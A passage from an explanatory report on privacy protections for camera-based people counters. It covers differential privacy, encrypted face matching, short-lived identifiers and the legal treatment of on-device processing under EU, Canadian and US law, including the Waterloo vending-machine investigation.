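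The owner can reduce the noise by blacking out places where people linger, such as a bench, because this shortens the longest time that anyone is visible. On the three test videos, blacking out such places shortened that time by a factor of 1.7 to 9.7. Counting over longer periods also helps, because the noise stays the same while the total grows. Each frame has its own privacy budget, and the system refuses a request when the frames needed for it have too little budget left.

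The designers report accuracy of 79% to 99% compared with the same software running without protection. The 79% came from the test closest to an ordinary people counter, which counted 576 people walking towards a campus over 12 hours. The best results were for questions that hardly concern individuals, such as how many trees had leaves. To time a red traffic light, the system blacked out everything except the light, so it needed no noise. The relevant figure for footfall is therefore 79%, which does not account for the counting software's own errors.

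### People who stay longer than the limit

Shop assistants may be in view for eight hours a day, while a customer comes for half an hour a week. Noise large enough to hide the assistants would drown out the count of customers. *Privid* suggests that the owner can set the limits for customers if everybody already knows who works there. But even if everybody knows that a woman works in a shop, her employer might use the statistics to check when she was at her counter. The same weakness affects street vendors and people who sleep in doorways. Blacking out a doorway protects the people sleeping there better, but also removes them from the count.

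Protection weakens gradually as someone exceeds the limit, K. A person who appears twice as often as K allows gets a weaker guarantee of 2ε instead of ε. If the limit is two appearances, a woman who passes twice a day has the full guarantee of ε for any single day, but only 7ε for whether she came at all that week.

The difference is large. Suppose an attacker wants to detect her presence and accepts a share α of false alarms. The chance of detecting her is then at most

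min(α × e^ε, 1 − (1 − α) × e^(−ε))

With a 1% false-alarm rate and ε = 1, the attacker can detect her on a given day at most 2.7% of the time. Over a week, the total rises to 7ε and the limit to 99.9%. A real attack may not come close to that limit, but the guarantee no longer rules it out.

*Privid* also protects people only from the analysts. It assumes that the owner, who keeps the recordings, is honest. An intruder like the one at Verkada would find the original video, without noise. A counter that adds noise to its totals and then deletes its tracking data leaves much less for an intruder to steal.

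### Matching faces without a readable identifier

Noise can protect a measurement of crowd flow once someone has calculated it, but the cameras still have to establish who passed both places. Marzani and colleagues propose doing this with faces and encryption. Their design has two cameras, A and B, a server, and a client, which is the organisation that wants the number:

1. Camera A finds a face, computes an embedding from it and deletes the picture.
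2. A method called SimHash turns the embedding into a string of bits. It divides the space of possible embeddings with random planes, and each bit records on which side of one plane the embedding falls. Similar faces give strings that differ in few places.
3. A fuzzy extractor turns the string into a fixed identifier and some helper data, which camera A sends to camera B. If B sees a face with a similar enough string, it can use the helper data to produce exactly the same identifier.
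4. Each camera enters its identifiers in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. Each identifier sets a few of them to 1, in positions that depend on the identifier.
5. The cameras encrypt their filters with the client's public key and send them to the server. The type of encryption, called fully homomorphic, lets the server calculate with the bits without decrypting them. It multiplies each bit from A by the corresponding bit from B and adds up the products, which gives the number of positions set to 1 in both.
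6. The client decrypts this one number and converts it into an estimate of how many people passed both cameras.

The cameras start again after each period, typically five minutes, and discard the unencrypted filters.

The fuzzy extractor is needed because two pictures of the same woman never give exactly the same embedding. If the two embeddings are 30 degrees apart, a random plane separates them one time in six, so about 43 of 256 bits will differ. A stranger's embedding might be 90 degrees from hers and differ in about 128 bits. With a tolerance of 25%, or 64 bits, the extractor accepts the woman and rejects the stranger.

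For the last step, the client uses a formula for the number of people, n, in a filter of m bits where each person sets k bits and t bits are set in total:

n = −(m / k) × ln(1 − t / m)

In a filter of 1,000 bits with four per person, 330 set bits indicate about 100 people. Bits can match by chance, though. If 100 people pass camera A and 100 different people pass camera B, about 109 bits will be set in both filters, and the formula will give a count of 29 people who passed both. With 100,000 bits, chance matches add less than one person to the count, but the server must multiply a hundred times as many encrypted bits.

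Marzani and colleagues tested the fuzzy extractor on photographs of 130 people in varying light and poses. For each person, they gave four pictures to a simulated camera A and four others to camera B. With 256 bits and a tolerance of 25%, B reproduced the right identifier for 99.6% of the people (recall), and essentially every match was correct (precision 1.000). At 10%, B reproduced only 23.1% of the identifiers, because ordinary differences between pictures exceeded the tolerance.

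The researchers leave larger populations and video to future work, and they didn't test the whole process from face to encrypted total. Larger crowds could make the count much less accurate. With 130 people at each camera, there are 16,770 ways to confuse one person with another, and with 5,000 there are about 25 million. One false match in every 20 runs of the small test would still leave precision at 1.000 after rounding, but the same rate per pair would produce about 75 false matches in the larger crowd. That would badly inflate the count if only 100 people had actually walked from A to B.

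The test also didn't cover the participants colluding against the people they count. The client has the key and the server has the encrypted filters, so together they could decrypt a whole filter instead of one number. With a photograph of a woman and the helper data from camera A, they could then try to reproduce her identifier and check whether it is in the filter. Camera B records its visitors' faces and holds A's helper data, so even without collusion, it could be used to work out which visitors came from A if it can detect which faces reproduce an identifier.

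Encryption also doesn't hide what the answer reveals. If one woman passes camera A between 3:00 and 3:05 a.m., and the client learns that one person went from A to B, the client knows where she went. An earlier method by Marzani's group protects people in sparse crowds by including only a random sample of detections, but it doesn't work with identifiers that vary from picture to picture, as those from faces do. The system could instead add noise to the answer, or withhold it when the count is below a minimum.

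### Noise in a system for finding people

*CityGuard* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to embeddings instead of totals. The system searches a city's cameras for the person in a given picture. It caps the length of each embedding, adds random noise to every number in it, and searches the noisy versions. This is meant to limit what someone who gains access to the stored embeddings can learn about the people filmed.

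On pictures from outside a campus supermarket, the search had a rank-1 accuracy of 97.5% without noise. Fu and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 90.8% at ε = 2 and 86.4% at ε = 1, and they present this small loss as a sign that the method is practical. It also means that, even at ε = 1, anyone with permission to use the search still finds the right person almost nine times out of ten.

The two aims also conflict mathematically. Differential privacy for an embedding requires that the stored numbers would look much the same if they had come from somebody else, while a search requires them to look different. The formula that Fu and colleagues give for the noise shows how severe the conflict is:

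σ = 2B × √(2 × ln(1.25 / δ)) / ε

B is the maximum length of an embedding, σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each number, and δ is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. With δ = 0.00001 and ε = 1, σ is about 9.7 times B. Two embeddings can be at most 2B apart, so the noise on each number is nearly five times as large as the greatest possible distance between two embeddings. With that much noise, a search through hundreds of people seems very unlikely to be right 86.4% of the time. The experiment probably used less noise than the formula requires. If so, its accuracy figures don't show how well a search with the stated guarantee would work.

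### Simpler measures

An operator who only wants to know how busy a door is can protect privacy considerably without any of these systems. The easiest step is to count over longer periods, which also makes added noise less of a problem. At a door that 480 people use in eight hours, an error of 3 makes a one-minute count useless, but it is only 5% of an average hour's count and less than 1% of the day's. A count over a longer period can still reveal that everyone invited to a union meeting attended.

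Minimum counts are popular because they are easy to explain, but they fail if readers can subtract one published figure from another. They can also distort the statistics. *Differentially Private Release of Hierarchical Origin/Destination Data with a TopDown Approach* (2024) sets out a method that combines a minimum with noise. It is useful for journeys between many places, because most pairs of places have no travellers and noise on all those zeros would invent journeys. The method adds noise only to counts above zero, and then replaces any result below a threshold with zero:

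t = 1 + 2 × ln(2 / δ) / ε

At ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the threshold is 30. If 240 people walk across a campus, 12 on each of 20 routes, the method will almost certainly report zero for every route, and a planner who adds up the counts will conclude that nobody used the routes.

Short-lived identifiers limit how long anyone can follow a person. *Monitoring Large Crowds With WiFi* (Determe, Azzagnuni and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in Brussels that counts phones. Each sensor combines a phone's address with a secret and turns the result into a code that is hard to reverse. All sensors use the same secret, so the system can avoid counting a phone twice when two sensors detect it. The secret changes every minute and the server deletes the old ones, so nobody can follow a phone's code for more than a minute. The researchers compared the counts with those of a camera system at a university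 library over nine weeks, and they consider the method suitable for crowds of at least a few hundred.

In the same way, a camera could give each person a new number every minute. It would have to delete its embeddings with each change, because anyone who has the embeddings from before and after can match them. New numbers also give little protection on a nearly empty street, where the only person at 3:01 is obviously the one who was there at 3:00. An operator who wants to measure a ten-minute walk between two buildings needs an identifier that lasts at least ten minutes.

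The table compares the measures, assuming that the camera and its software do what the operator says.

| Measure | What it makes harder | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Longer periods | Seeing when someone came or left | Conclusions about small or known groups |
| Minimum counts | Reading a count of one | Subtraction between published figures |
| Deletion | Stealing or searching old video and tracks | Live access, and whatever the totals reveal |
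| Short-lived identifiers | Following someone for long | Matching by embedding, by routine or in an empty place |
| Noise | Telling whether one person is in a total | Habits, facts about groups, and access to the exact data |
| Encrypted matching | Reading identifiers on the server | Small results, and cooperation between camera, server and key holder |
| Noisy embeddings | Using stolen embeddings, if the noise is large enough | Searches by authorised users |

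For a doorway, the first five measures work well together. The counter can delete each track once the person has crossed, give the next person an unrelated number, and send an hourly total with noise already added. Adding the noise on the device is better than adding it on the server, where an intruder would find the exact totals. The operator can leave small rooms out of the published figures, since noise makes their counts useless anyway.

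### A camera that doesn't follow the rules

Every measure in the table depends on trusting the device that sees the original video. A camera could publish correctly noised totals while saving each face to a memory card, and its output would look the same as that of a camera that saved nothing. Similarly, the encrypted filter in Marzani and colleagues' scheme doesn't prove that the camera deleted the pictures. Remote attestation can help by confirming which software the camera loaded, which noise and encryption can't do.

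Noise even makes some kinds of cheating harder to detect. An inspector can check a counter that reports exact totals by standing at the door for an hour and comparing, but if the totals are supposed to include random errors, a small discrepancy is no cause for suspicion. Someone who controls the camera could also hide a message in the "random" errors. With noise at a scale of 1, each total can hide about 2.4 bits, so sending a single DeepDish embedding through hourly totals in two directions would take about five weeks.

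If a separate device restricts what leaves the camera, the operator can reduce this risk by having that device add the noise. The camera then sends the device exact totals, which an inspector can check against a hand count. The random errors that the device adds make any message hidden in those totals much harder to read.

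## Does the law treat on-camera counting as anonymous?

A camera has to capture people's images before it can count them. Regulators in the Netherlands, France and Canada treat that capture as handling personal data, even if the camera deletes each image within milliseconds. The operator therefore has legal duties before the counter produces any totals, even though vendors often call a counter anonymous because it sends only totals. The totals themselves are probably personal data if they come from a lecturer's one-person office, but an hourly figure for a busy library door almost certainly isn't.

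### Personal, pseudonymous and anonymous data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Someone is identifiable if the operator or somebody else could identify them by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology involved. A picture of someone a colleague would recognise is personal data even without a name. "Processing" covers any operation on the data, from collecting it to erasing it, and the GDPR sets no minimum duration for it.

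Data is pseudonymous if a number or code replaces the person's identity but someone still has the information to link the two. France's data protection regulator, CNIL (2025), gives a lookup table as the most common example and points out that privacy law still applies to such data, but not to anonymous data. The CNIL considers data anonymous only if three risks are all negligible: that someone could single out one person's records, link several records to the same person, or infer facts about people that the data doesn't contain. A total of 212 people at the library door meets this test, but number 47's path across the campus doesn't, because someone could use it to single her out and link her visits.

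An operator that processes personal data must follow the GDPR's principles. Purpose limitation means deciding in advance what the data is for and not reusing it for something incompatible. Data minimisation means collecting no more than that purpose requires. As Kloosterman and Reid explain, a university that wants to know how many people are in a lecture hall doesn't need to know whether they are men or women, or whether they look happy.

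The GDPR treats large-scale, systematic monitoring of publicly accessible places as high-risk, so the operator must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The assessment must describe the system, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures planned to address them.

### A fraction of a second on the sensor

The Dutch Data Protection Authority told the Leiden newspaper Mare that processing personal data "on the sensor" is still processing personal data. Its spokesperson was explaining the law in general, because the authority hadn't investigated the university's cameras.

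The spokesperson added that anonymising data on the sensor may intrude less on people's privacy than processing it centrally. Less intrusion makes a system more likely to be lawful when the operator weighs it against the benefits. But the spokesperson also warned that anonymisation is very difficult when a system monitors people's locations and behaviour over a long time, and that a major risk may remain if someone can easily switch the anonymisation off remotely. An operator who processes video on the camera therefore still has to justify the counter, but may find this easier to do.

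The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted guidelines on video devices in January 2020. They call for stronger justification the longer an operator stores video, especially beyond 72 hours. They also explain when a camera processes biometric data to identify someone. The GDPR prohibits such processing unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

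The EDPB gives the example of a shop that adjusts its advertisements to customers' age and gender. The special rules for biometric data don't apply if the system only classifies people and creates no templates for recognising individuals. They do apply if the shop stores templates of customers' features to recognise them when they return or enter another area, even if it never learns their names. Counting footfall is therefore less likely to fall under these rules than counting unique visitors or measuring crowd flow by face. It's harder to tell whether the rules cover whole-body embeddings, because these reflect both build, which is a bodily characteristic, and clothes, which aren't.

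Experts disagree about whether ordinary video contains sensitive data. Bart Jacobs, the professor who advised Mare, argued that the Leiden cameras process sensitive data because pictures can reveal ethnicity, religion or health. Under the EDPB's guidelines, video of someone in a wheelchair is health data only if the operator uses it to draw conclusions about health, so video used only to count people wouldn't qualify.

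### Depth silhouettes in the Paris metro

Some operators try to avoid personal data by using a sensor that doesn't capture faces. RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, worked with the CNIL from January to April 2024 on time-of-flight sensors. These produce a depth image by sending out infrared or laser light and measuring how long it takes to return. They can ignore everything outside a chosen range, such as three to ten metres.

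The CNIL concluded that whether such a system is anonymous depends on more than the sensor. In most of the places RATP had in mind, security cameras already filmed the same scene, so someone could compare a silhouette with the video and see whose it was. The CNIL considered this possibility enough to make the silhouettes personal data, even if nobody made the comparison. The best entry in the ceiling-camera competition matched depth images with colour ones, which supports the CNIL's caution.

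Even where there are no security cameras, the CNIL treats the silhouettes as personal data if the operator uses them to send staff to a particular person, such as an intruder. The system then affects that person directly, and staff will often find out who they are.

This is a strict standard, and most universities with security cameras in their corridors would not meet it. But the CNIL also calls depth sensors a strong form of data minimisation, which can help an operator show that its system is necessary and proportionate. Like the Dutch regulator, the CNIL favours less revealing sensors but does not exempt them from the law.

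### What France counts as statistics

The CNIL calls cameras with automatic image analysis "augmented" cameras, and CNIL (2024) lists counting the people in a space as one example of their use. The GDPR lets people object to certain uses of their data, but objecting to such a camera at a doorway is almost impossible. According to IAPP's *CNIL draft recommendation on smart cameras*, companies suggested that people could opt out by making a gesture or wearing a distinctive sign. The CNIL rejected this as too great a burden on passers-by. A camera that recognised objectors and skipped them would have to store a description of each one, which would be more intrusive than counting them.

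French law makes an exception to the right to object for statistics. According to CNIL's *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024), a summary of the legal rules, the system must produce only anonymous, aggregated results, and its purpose must not be to trigger an immediate decision. An operator that meets both conditions can set aside the right to object if it is carrying out a task in the public interest, or if objections would prevent reliable results or couldn't work in practice.

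The first three rows of the table are the CNIL's own examples. The other rows apply its criteria to uses in Leiden and Amsterdam, which French rules don't cover.

| Use of the count | Statistical? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Showing passengers which metro trains are least full | Yes, if the figures are anonymous | It only informs people |
| Closing a concert hall or platform when it is full | No | The count triggers the closure |
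| Sending staff when a crowd becomes too dense | No | The count triggers the intervention |
| Planning cleaning and opening hours | Probably | Managers decide later, using totals |
| Telling a manager that a lecture is too full | Probably not, if the system exists for this | Someone acts on the count at once |
| Making a crowded street one-way | Probably not | The count triggers the change |

The distinction doesn't always match the risk to privacy. A display that sends passengers to a different train qualifies, but closing a platform doesn't, even though it may prevent a crush and needs no information about any individual. A use that fails the test can still be legal if the operator offers a workable way to object or relies on a legal text that removes the right to object and sets safeguards. Public bodies can adopt such texts themselves within their powers, but not for policing.

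The CNIL says that police use requires a specific law in France. For example, a town may not run software on its street cameras to detect illegal dumping and punish those responsible unless a law permits it. The 2023 law for the Paris Olympics allowed a trial of software that alerted police and other services to eight kinds of event, including dangerous crowd density. It banned face recognition and automatic links to other personal data. Lawmakers therefore recognised that monitoring a crowd can affect public freedoms even if the software identifies nobody.

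The CNIL also considers whether the results themselves are anonymous. For systems that count people or measure flows, it says that recording a count only once it reaches a minimum is necessary but "rarely sufficient". In the library desk example, the totals are no longer effectively anonymous if readers can work out by subtraction that a particular student was there. But data protection law does little for the worshippers when police watch their mosque because of a count of 380, since that total doesn't relate to any identifiable person.

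An operator also has to show that its purpose justifies using a camera. In July 2025 the CNIL decided that cameras estimating customers' ages before they bought age-restricted goods were neither necessary nor proportionate, according to Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025). Customers had to have their faces analysed to make a purchase. A camera that only counts people analyses much less and doesn't affect anyone's purchase, but the operator still has to explain why an infrared beam wouldn't be enough.

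### A vendor that receives only numbered tracks

Suppose a university's cameras record people's movements, and the university sends the records to a vendor with each person labeled by a number instead of a name. The university can identify person 47 by linking her record to a door-card log, but the vendor can't. In September 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on a similar situation in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about a failed bank.

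The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español. It sent pseudonymised versions of some comments to the auditing company Deloitte. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors EU institutions, that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their data. The EDPS agreed, a lower court annulled its decision, and the EDPS appealed.

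The Court of Justice of the EU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) reports two findings relevant to cameras. First, pseudonymised data isn't necessarily personal data for everyone who holds it, because pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. Second, the duty to inform people depends on what the organisation collecting the data knows at the time of collection. The Single Resolution Board therefore had to tell people that their data might go to Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The court set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

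The case concerned a regulation that applies only to EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR uses the same definitions of personal data and pseudonymisation. The numbered tracks might therefore be anonymous for the vendor but personal data for the university, which would still have to put up signs and disclose who receives the data.

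The vendor can't assume it benefits from the ruling, because it may be able to log in to the cameras and watch the people whose tracks it receives. A vendor that also receives face embeddings, as Mappedin did from the Canadian malls, would find it hard to show that it has no realistic way to recognise anyone. The vendor has a stronger case if it receives only short tracks from a single doorway and can't access the camera.

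The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July 2026, states that whether data relates to an identifiable person may vary from one holder to another. Once final, the guidelines are due to replace a 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The CNIL relied on that opinion in its advice to RATP, which described anonymisation as making identification impossible for anyone. The new approach is less absolute, but it would probably not change the result for RATP, because RATP has both the silhouettes and the security video.

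According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026), the draft also recommends that organisations reassess anonymised data periodically, because AI and other methods of re-identification keep improving. Under this recommendation, an operator that archives old tracks as "anonymous" would have to keep checking whether they still are, unless it deletes them.

### Will the definition change?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would have added to the GDPR's definition of personal data that information isn't personal data for one holder merely because someone else could identify the person. A vendor with numbered tracks could then have cited the GDPR itself instead of arguing from a court ruling about a bank.

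The EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and the EDPS, opposed the change. They warned in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* that it went beyond the court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also argued that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

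The member states' governments took the same side in the negotiating position they announced on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. On November 17, *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) described the GDPR changes as still planned. The existing definition therefore remains in force, and a company buying a counter now shouldn't rely on a narrower one.

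### Where the AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems largely by purpose. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement (Legance, *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The annex covers three biometric uses: identifying people at a distance by comparing them with a reference database, sorting people by sensitive or protected characteristics, and recognising emotions.

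Plain counting does none of these things, so it falls outside the biometric rules. The same camera can fall under those rules if someone changes its settings. According to Kloosterman and Reid, the Xovis cameras in Leiden could estimate people's moods. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans sorting people by their biometric data to infer their race, religion or sexual orientation. With some exceptions, it bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places.

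The Act is less clear about estimating age and gender. Its annex refers to "sensitive or protected" characteristics, which could include them, but its introduction refers to the GDPR's list of sensitive data, which doesn't include either. The Act is also unclear about re-identification without names. Searching for a known suspect's face is clearly biometric identification, but matching an unnamed person's red coat at two doors may not involve biometric data or establish anyone's identity. The GDPR applies in both cases.

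Even a system that only counts people could become high-risk if an employer bought it to evaluate staff, for example by monitoring how long the lecturer stays in her office. On May 7, 2026, the Council and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on a revised timetable for the duties that apply to high-risk systems in Annex III, but left the more contested GDPR changes for later.

### Snack machines at the University of Waterloo

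In February 2024, a vending machine at the University of Waterloo in Canada displayed an error message containing "FacialRecognition.App.exe". Students complained to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, whose report *Privacy Complaint PX24-00001* (2025, revised that August) is one of the most detailed official examinations of on-device counting.

The university had hired Adaria to provide snack machines at 29 locations. Adaria got the machines from Mars, which had contracted the software company Invenda to make them. The face-detection software came from another company. The university first named the wrong software supplier to the commissioner's office, so the report had to be revised.

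Each machine had a small camera that constantly watched the space in front of it. For every video frame, the software looked for faces, extracted their features and estimated each person's age and gender. It also counted people by comparing the current frame with the previous one and adding anyone who didn't match a person in the earlier one. When someone bought a snack, the machine sent Invenda's cloud the time, the estimated age and gender, and the number of people.

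Invenda said the software worked "entirely locally" and did not store or transmit any images. The investigator, John Gayle, found no evidence that the companies had kept or used personal information beyond the initial capture. The machines therefore did roughly what supporters of edge processing recommend, although they also estimated age and gender.

Gayle disagreed with the university's argument that the sensor's resolution was too low for it to be a camera. The sensor recorded at least 640 by 480 pixels, and he cited research suggesting that a face about 20 pixels wide can be enough to identify someone. The machines also stood indoors, in fixed positions, close to their customers. The technical documents included a sample input image of photographic quality in which a face was clearly identifiable.

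The university also argued that images held for a few milliseconds weren't recorded information. Ontario's law for public institutions explicitly applies its collection rules to unrecorded information too, and Gayle found that the software had held images in memory long enough to convert them. He concluded, as Canadian commissioners had in the Cadillac Fairview case, that capturing the images was a collection of personal information, "however transient".

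A public institution in Ontario may collect personal information only if a statute expressly authorises it, law enforcement uses the information, or the collection is necessary for a lawful activity. Selling snacks was a lawful activity, but capturing customers' faces wasn't necessary for it. Age and gender estimates were at best helpful, and under an earlier court ruling that isn't enough. The collection was therefore a privacy breach. The university also hadn't told anyone about it, so people couldn't avoid the machines. By contrast, the commissioner had decided in 2024 that McMaster University could record students during online exams, because instructors needed the recordings to check for cheating.

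Gayle didn't decide whether counting alone would have been legal. The same test could be hard for a people counter to pass, because an institution must use another method if that method would achieve the purpose. A university that only wanted to schedule cleaning would have to explain why it needed a camera. An overhead camera that captured no recognisable images might avoid the problem altogether.

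The university had a good contract with Adaria, which required compliance with privacy law, secure deletion and protection of personal information, and allowed the university to commission audits. But the university had skipped its usual risk assessment because it believed the machines would collect only payment information. Adaria's proposal had mentioned new "intelligent" machines that needed heavy traffic or people lingering nearby, and Gayle thought this should have prompted questions. Adaria apparently didn't know about the face detection. The university switched the feature off in February 2024, removed the machines in March and later agreed to follow Gayle's recommendations. Since July 2025, Ontario law has made privacy assessments mandatory in similar circumstances.

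In 2025, a British Columbia court refused to let shoppers bring a class action against Cadillac Fairview over the mall directories. The shoppers' expert had relied entirely on the commissioners' findings, which the court couldn't treat as proof. The only expert evidence left was the company's, which was that the embeddings couldn't identify anyone or be turned back into faces. Experiments have identified people and reconstructed faces from other face-recognition embeddings, so this testimony was a weak basis for a general conclusion about embeddings. Gayle pointed out that the court hadn't decided the merits of the case or rejected the finding that capturing images counted as collection. Still, people whose images disappeared within milliseconds may struggle to prove in court that a camera captured them.

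### A different answer in each American city

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, so the rules depend on where a camera is, who runs it and what it extracts. Illinois has one of the strictest biometric laws. Since 2008, private companies there have needed written consent to collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and people can sue for violations. The law exempts state and local government. It also excludes photographs and descriptions such as height, so it is unlikely to cover an overhead camera that only counts people. A mall that computed face embeddings would be at much greater risk of a lawsuit.

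Brief processing may sometimes fall outside even this law. In *Zellmer v. Meta*, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the law didn't cover numerical "face signatures" because, on the evidence in that case, they couldn't identify anyone. European and Canadian regulators would still have asked about the photograph the software analysed.

California's privacy law, which applies mainly to larger businesses, counts gait patterns as biometric information if they can identify someone. A shop that recognised returning customers by how they walked could therefore face different rules in California and Illinois.

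Surveillance ordinances in Seattle, Oakland, San Francisco and San Diego require city departments to get approval for surveillance technology, whether or not it collects biometrics. San Diego adopted its ordinance in 2022, nearly six years after approving the streetlight cameras. These ordinances can force a public debate about a people counter before a city buys it, but they don't apply to shops. Portland, Oregon, bans businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public, but the ban doesn't cover simply counting people.

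### Testing the case that brief processing is low-risk

Operators can reasonably argue that the law should treat a counter more leniently than a security camera, because nobody looks at the images, the software doesn't need to know who anyone is, and there is very little to steal. Ricardo Catalan, Leiden University's data protection officer, told Mare in 2021 that hackers were very unlikely to steal images before the cameras anonymised them, and that the impact of a theft would be limited because anyone can walk into the university's lecture buildings.

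The argument about theft is strong when an intruder copies whatever is on the device and leaves. A camera that keeps 30 days of video would give that intruder more than six million times as much footage as DeepDish, which keeps 0.4 seconds. But an intruder who stayed on the device for a month could collect 30 days of video from either camera.

Public access to a building is a weaker argument for the operator. A student expects other people to see her enter, but she doesn't expect the university to be able to record her path along a corridor. The operator's case also depends on the camera's settings. The Dutch regulator warned that if a supplier can remotely switch a camera from totals to live video, brief processing is only how the system works today and could change.

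Catalan first advised that an operator could skip a DPIA because the risk is low. That reasoning is circular, because an operator can't know the risk is low until it has checked what the device stores and sends, and who can change the device. If the counter does delete everything within a second, the assessment should be short and will give the operator evidence for its claim. In Ontario, the commissioner's guidance lets an institution skip the assessment if a project involves no personal information, but advises it to write down how it reached that conclusion. The University of Waterloo gave Gayle no such explanation for its snack machines.
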